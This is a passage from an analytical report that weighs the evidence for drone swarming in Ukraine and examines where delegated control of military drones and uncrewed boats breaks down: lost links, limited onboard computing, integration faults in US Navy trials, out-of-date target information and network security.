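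In Rozouvan's account of the interview, Pavlenko was mainly discussing what the Russians can do. He said they had not achieved a swarming capability and struggled to bring more than ten piloted drones to a distant target area at once. He also distinguished swarms from the "combination attacks" that Russia mounts at least once a week, with waves of Shaheds, ballistic missiles, and loitering munitions that carry mesh radios. His remark that swarming software is not combat proven was general, but his job is to stop enemy drones, and he may not have been thinking of a Ukrainian company's trench attacks.

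His phrase "combat proven" also sets a higher standard than "used in combat". The public accounts of Swarmer's missions give the number of uses but not how often the drones hit, how many were lost, or whether the same drones would have done worse with pilots. The SBU's experience with Altius suggests that an army can use a weapon many times without proving much about it.

Tollast disagrees with the press more about scale than about definitions. His definition of swarming is demanding: groups of "collectively intelligent drones that autonomously react to new situations". A three-drone group that changes its plan when a battery runs low goes some way toward meeting it. He also accepts that uncrewed vehicles in Ukraine have "to an extent" begun to work as a system.

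He and the officer may both be right, given the scale of the war. If the rough figure of 5,000 uses by September 2025 is right, that is about ten a day over the 17 months since April 2024, along a front of more than 1,000 kilometres and in a war that consumes millions of small drones a year. A unit that flies one of these missions every few days could honestly call them routine, even if they hardly register for an analyst looking at the whole war.

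Tollast acknowledges the lack of battlefield swarming in Ukraine. His view deserves particular weight because he wants Britain to buy systems that let one operator run many vehicles, and successful swarms in Ukraine would have been his best evidence. He warns readers not to judge the idea by the absence of swarms there and points to other gains, such as small drones launched from uncrewed boats that have destroyed costly air defences.

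Even Fink's sales pitch for a new product gives Tollast some support. Fink said other countries would need Swarmer's planned kit for intercepting drones because Ukraine has only partial solutions, which "highly competent, highly trained" people join together by hand. He was talking about interceptors rather than bombers, but interception is one of the jobs Ukraine most needs to automate.

Small groups of drones that divide an attack among themselves have probably been in use in Ukraine since 2024. The evidence is the account of one anonymous officer, the claims of a company whose share price benefits from them, and technical details that are reasonably consistent with each other. Evidence for frequent use across the army is much weaker, and there is hardly any for attacks in which more than ten drones share a task. A count by Ukraine's armed forces of missions in which the software assigned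 the targets would be better evidence than another 100,000 missions counted by Swarmer's present method.

The table grades each combat record and lists separately whether anyone has reported drones sharing a task.

| Product | What happened in combat | Evidence grade | Shared tasks in combat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer, total missions | More than 100,000 by drones with its operating system | Used in combat by the vendor's account | In an unknown share |
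| Swarmer, small groups | More than 100 uses by one unit, usually with three drones | Reported in combat by an officer | Yes |
| Shield AI Nova | Israeli forces explored tunnels in Gaza in October 2023 | Reported in combat by a journalist | None reported |
| Shield AI V-BAT, missile-system flight | Found a Russian air-defence system in 2024 | Reported in combat, from Ukrainian documents | No |
| Shield AI V-BAT, 2025 totals | More than 35 missions and 200 targets | Used in combat by the vendor's account | None reported |
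| Auterion Skynode kits | 6,000 autonomous strikes | Used in combat by the vendor's account | None reported |
| Auterion Nemyx | None reported | Announced for Ukraine, demonstrated elsewhere | None reported |
| Anduril Altius | The SBU reportedly had crashes and misses, and stopped using it | Reported in combat by the press | None reported |
| Anduril Ghost | Reconnaissance in Ukraine | Used in combat by the vendor's account | None reported |
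| Helsing HX-2 swarms with Altra | None reported | Announced | None reported |
| LUCAS | Attacks by US forces, without Hivemind | Reported in combat | None reported |
| Israeli drone group, 2021 | More than 30 missions in Gaza | Reported in combat by the press | Claimed, without details |

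## Where delegated control breaks down

Reports from combat seldom explain why a mission failed, partly because a crew can't examine a drone that went down behind enemy lines. Trials, audits and interviews with developers offer better evidence of what goes wrong when software carries out an order.

### Lost and jammed links

When jamming or terrain cuts the link to the operator, a vehicle keeps some of its functions and loses others.

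| Function | After the link to the operator fails |
|---|---|
| Staying in the air and following the planned route | Continues, if the vehicle can still work out its position |
| Following a target that the operator has already selected | Continues |
| Finding a new target | Continues only if the onboard software can recognise targets |
| Sharing work with other drones | Continues while the links between the drones hold |
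| Receiving new orders, approvals or an abort command | Stops |
| Reporting to the operator | Stops, so the operator sees old information |

Vendors' main remedy is to move more functions on board. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* (October 2025) describes terminal guidance as fairly standard on FPV drones. Navigation is harder. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that jamming and terrain disrupted the flight plans of Anduril's first Ghost helicopters in Ukraine.

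Shield AI and the Ukrainian company Iron Belly have tested a way to attack a target 100 kilometres or more away without a continuous link. In a trial that the Kyiv Independent described, a V-BAT photographed a parked car from every angle and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used its own camera to navigate to the car. Soon after launch, light rain blurred the camera and the D4 strayed off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected itself and reached the car.

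The recovery counts in the software's favour. But when software uses a camera in place of a radio link, rain can block the camera much as a jammer blocks the radio. The operators in this trial could choose to wait, but a crew that had really lost its link would not have had that option.

Russia appears to have removed the control link from a strike drone called V2U. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian specialists who analysed intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control one. The drones seem to use visual markings to coordinate in groups. Removing the control link means it can't be jammed, but also that nobody can recall the drone.

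A weak link also leaves the operator unsure what to do when a drone hasn't acknowledged an order. If the order was to investigate a bridge, sending a second drone may put two there, and waiting may mean that none goes. Asking for another confirmation doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the last message can always be lost.

Designers can make the uncertainty less harmful. If each order has its own number, the operator can resend it without the drone treating the copies as new orders. An expiry time also helps, and Lattice's Investigate task can include one. If the order expires at 10:15, the operator knows that no drone will start on it after that, even if the link is still down.

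An operator's equipment can fail without enemy action. In July 2026, about 10,000 American soldiers tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the US Army's new battlefield network, in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that hardware overheated and connections failed fairly often. Some soldiers got antennas working again by covering them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Others kept whiteboard maps to back up their tablets, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

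### Limited onboard computing

Terminal guidance needs little computing power because a person has already found the target. A tracker that searches a patch of 100 by 100 pixels examines 10,000 pixels per frame, while software that looks for targets across a full high-definition picture examines about two million, or 200 times as many. That software must also do more work on each part of the picture, because a vehicle could be of any type, at any distance and seen from any side.

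A drone most needs to recognise targets by itself when it has lost its connection, so the computer that does this has to be on board, even though a data centre could do it easily. An onboard computer uses battery power, adds weight and is usually destroyed with the drone.

Cost is as much of an obstacle as weight. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a vision module for about $70. The module handles roughly the last 500 metres of flight and adds 10 to 20 per cent to the cost of a drone, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*. Its software recognises a vehicle as it drives through shadow or under trees, where a simpler tracker would lose it. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told the Kyiv Independent that in one brigade's preliminary results, his products had raised the hit rate from 20 to 80 per cent.

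If Azhnyuk's figures are right, a more powerful computer is hard to justify by accuracy alone. One that cost $700 and doubled the price of an FPV drone could raise the hit rate from 80 per cent to 100 at most, a gain of a quarter, but the same budget would buy half as many drones. The computer would be worth its price only if it reduced the number of pilots needed, which means it would have to find targets without them.

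Azhnyuk hopes to do that eventually. He said full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but mass deployment was nowhere in sight. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of Sine Engineering, said his company wasn't pursuing full autonomy and pointed out that Tesla had spent ten years on self-driving cars without making one that people could be sure of.

The software also needs good footage to learn from, so better processors alone wouldn't solve the whole problem. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said software trained on it can tell a tank from a person, but can't reliably tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

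People who work with the drones gave similar assessments. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian National Guard programmer known as Jack said the available technology was "task-level autonomy", meaning tracking, assisted navigation and terminal guidance. These functions assist a pilot, so his term covers less than task-level control does. A colleague known as Walrus said both sides were already capable of more but had not widely adopted it.

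Reports from 2026 support Walrus. In January, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) cited a New York Times report that Russia and Ukraine were both fielding drones that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control. Russia has since unveiled the Geran-4, which finds and strikes targets by itself, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*. Scaleout's trial in Sweden and Auterion's claims about target recognition in Ukraine also support Walrus.

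CSIS reports that the V2U carries enough onboard computing to run perception and decision-making software, and judges that Russia has likely used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. This makes the V2U the most direct counterexample to the idea that limited computing power prevents autonomous targeting. The V2U is a winged drone, so it doesn't show whether the cheapest quadcopters could carry the same computing. But the Kyiv Independent's conclusion that full autonomy was "likely to stay" out of reach now looks too strong.

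Bondar's point about telling people apart has held up better. CSIS notes that Russia has kept deploying the V2U despite the civilian casualties it has caused. In the Pentagon's June 2026 trial, commanders had to reject drones' proposals to attack civilian pickups. A small computer can now choose a target, but there is much less evidence that it can choose the right one when civilians are present.

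The vendors' most practical remedy is to narrow the model's task. A model that has to recognise three types of large military vehicle in a small area needs less computing power and has fewer chances to go wrong than one that has to recognise anything a soldier might want to attack.

### When software from several makers has to work together

An uncrewed boat may have an engine controller from its builder, autonomy software from a second company and a control station on shore. Each part can work in its own tests and still fail when joined to the others. For example, one program may send "stop" as the command to hold position, while another cuts the engine on receiving it. The US Navy had three serious incidents with such boats in trials off California or elsewhere between May and July 2025.

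In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats running Anduril's Lattice rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Wall Street Journal's account, quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, names the software but not the boats' builder. The Journal counted more than a dozen idle boats, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews were still towing them to shore at nine the next morning.

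If one boat malfunctions in open water, stopping is sensible, but a dozen boats that stop together become obstacles for every other vessel in the exercise. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected immediately. They also accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed, and that large integration events are the right place to find such problems because they combine systems built on different assumptions (reported in Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*).

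The June incident is the best documented. Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes, describes a test of boats called GARCs, built by BlackSea Technologies. Some ran software from Anduril and others from the defence contractor L3Harris. Support boats were towing the GARCs out of the harbour with their autonomy switched off when an operator on the dock accidentally sent one of the boats running L3Harris software a message that disabled its safety lock.

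Once active, the GARC's software had to keep it 80 metres away from every other object, including the boat towing it. The GARC sped off while still roped to the towboat, swerved from side to side and capsized it. The towboat's captain had no way to take control of the drone. Another crew put its boat between the captain in the water and the advancing drone, and a third crew pulled the captain out. The 80-metre rule would have made sense at sea, but the software made no allowance for a tow rope.

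The Navy's spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" and said the activity had stopped for a safety stand-down and was adding procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The drone boats also got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. BlackSea didn't comment, while L3Harris said that the operator wasn't its employee and that its software had shown it could control equipment from different manufacturers.

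In July, a boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters named Saronic and BlackSea as the builders but did not say which boat had stalled or whose software either was running. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes video of a black boat hitting a grey one that was adrift.

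| Incident in 2025 | Builder of the boats | Autonomy software | Company response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, boats idled | Not named | Anduril's Lattice | Anduril said it had fixed the fault |
| June, towboat capsized | BlackSea | L3Harris | L3Harris said the operator wasn't its employee |
| July, collision | Saronic and BlackSea | Not named | Both builders declined to comment |

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. Neither the unit nor the company has confirmed that L3Harris software was involved in the July incident. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety. A person with direct knowledge blamed both the June and July incidents on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software.

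The usual remedy is a shared message standard, and the U.S. Navy is still developing open architectures that let its boats run both government and commercial software. As with the Air Force's A-GRA, a standard doesn't remove the need to test each combination of boat and software. Three types of boat and three autonomy products make nine combinations, or 36 if the Navy keeps two software versions of each boat and each product in use. The June accident suggests that testing should also cover situations where the autonomy is supposed to be off.

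### A correct mission to the wrong place

Software can carry out an order perfectly and still hit the wrong target if the order was based on wrong information. Fink and Westlake, who develop Swarmer's software, argued in September 2026 that a strike on the wrong target is an operational failure however well the drone navigated. They warned that once drones are in contested airspace and communications start to fail, a crew may have little chance to correct weak intelligence.

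This argument comes from people who know the product, but they don't describe a specific mistaken strike to support it. It is still credible because a company that sells autonomy has little to gain by saying that autonomy can make bad information more harmful.

Part of the problem is that information goes out of date quickly. A truck driving at 30 kilometres per hour can be anywhere within five kilometres after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After 20 minutes, the distance is ten kilometres and the area is about 314 square kilometres. Doubling the age of the report quadruples the area the drone may have to search. The D4 that got lost in the rain for 20 minutes was looking for a parked car. If the target had been a moving truck, the V-BAT's pictures would still have shown what it looked like, but they would have been little help in locating it.

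The information in an order can also be wrong from the start. A scout may misread a map, or an old photograph may show a headquarters that has since become a clinic. The drone would find the building at the location given in the order, and its camera would confirm the match.

Fink and Westlake want NATO to define how accurate, recent and well verified information must be before armies use it to task autonomous systems. They write that Ukrainian units already have practical thresholds, though many are specific to one unit, product or type of mission. They also cite as an example Swarmer's partnership with Molfar Intelligence, which cross-checks satellite observations, geolocated photographs and battlefield reports. Swarmer can use the verified data to improve object recognition.

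That partnership gives Swarmer a commercial interest in the proposed standard, but an army could adopt the standard without buying either company's product. It could set different time limits for different targets, so that a report of a bridge might be valid for months and a report of a truck for two minutes. A drone with a camera can also check that the target still matches the description. The check would show that a truck had left but not that a headquarters had become a clinic, so it can't replace someone who knows what is inside the building.

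### Security of the shared network

Joining sensors, vehicles and commanders in one network speeds up the flow of information, but it also means that one stolen account or compromised program can give an intruder access to much of the network. An intruder who could only read data might learn where friendly troops were, while one who could also change it might move a target on the map or create a task. A vehicle that accepted that task would carry it out as it would a legitimate one.

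NGC2 is the best documented example of the risk. Anduril leads the prototype, which is built around Lattice, and its partners are Palantir, Microsoft and smaller companies. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army's chief technology officer, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the prototype as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance, and that the system did not log users' actions.

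The Army had not assessed the security of some outside companies' applications. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Anduril had boasted of a working prototype in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract. Chiulli thought the pace was part of the trouble, writing that "there seems to be a rush to get capabilities into the system", as quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

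The memo assessed how likely an intrusion was and did not report one. It also covered the whole prototype, so its findings aren't about Lattice alone. Anduril called it an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found flaws in its platform. Chiulli's supervisor, Leonel Garciga, told Stone that the Army had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had flaws. His statement is stronger evidence of the fixes than Anduril's, though he too was responsible for the system.

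The Army has since described more permanent changes. It is adding controls that tie access to a person's identity and attributes, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Axios reported that by August 2026, security teams were scanning applications before they joined the network and continuously afterwards. In a recent test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators looked for signs of an intrusion.

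Quarantine limits the damage an intruder can do, but it can also cut off a program the crew needs mid-mission, such as the one that sends cancellations to drones. Security can also get in soldiers' way more directly. An early version of the tablet software made them type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once.

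In June 2026, the Army chose Anduril to lead the data layer that all versions of NGC2 will share (U.S. Army, *Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). That choice suggests the Army was satisfied with the fixes, but it doesn't show that the network can withstand an attack. *Army Modernization* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, says Army evaluators found the communications equipment resilient in a January and February test but had not stressed it to full capacity. The evaluators left testing of disrupted links, system vulnerabilities and survival against new threats for later.

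### What better software can cure

The table ranks the causes by how much of the problem better software could remove, starting with the most.

| Cause | What software can do | What else an army needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faults between products | Correct most of them once a joint test has exposed them | Time and money to test each combination |
| Weak network security | Restrict access, keep logs and isolate suspect programs | Staff to investigate, and tests against skilled attackers |
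| Limited onboard computing | Use smaller models for narrower jobs | Better cameras and processors, or fewer drones for the same money |
| Lost links | Keep the vehicle on its mission and make old orders expire | Radios and relay aircraft, if people are to approve or stop a strike |
| Wrong information | Flag old reports and mismatched targets | Scouts, sensors and analysts to check the target |

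The first two rank high because engineers fixed many of the known faults within weeks. But both can return with any update, so repair is a permanent expense. The Army has requested about $4 billion for NGC2 in fiscal 2027 alone.

Radios are harder to improve quickly because each unit needs its own equipment. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control purchases, told DefenseScoop that supplying data and applications to higher headquarters is simpler than getting the right radios and computers to small units. The overload in Swarmer's early missions was an exception because software could relieve it. Drones still need launch crews even when everything else works.

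The last cause, wrong information, is the most dangerous in a strike. When a boat idles or a drone loses its way, the crew can usually see the failure and try again. But a drone sent to the wrong building reports success when it hits it, and better navigation, guidance and resistance to jamming make it more likely to reach that building.
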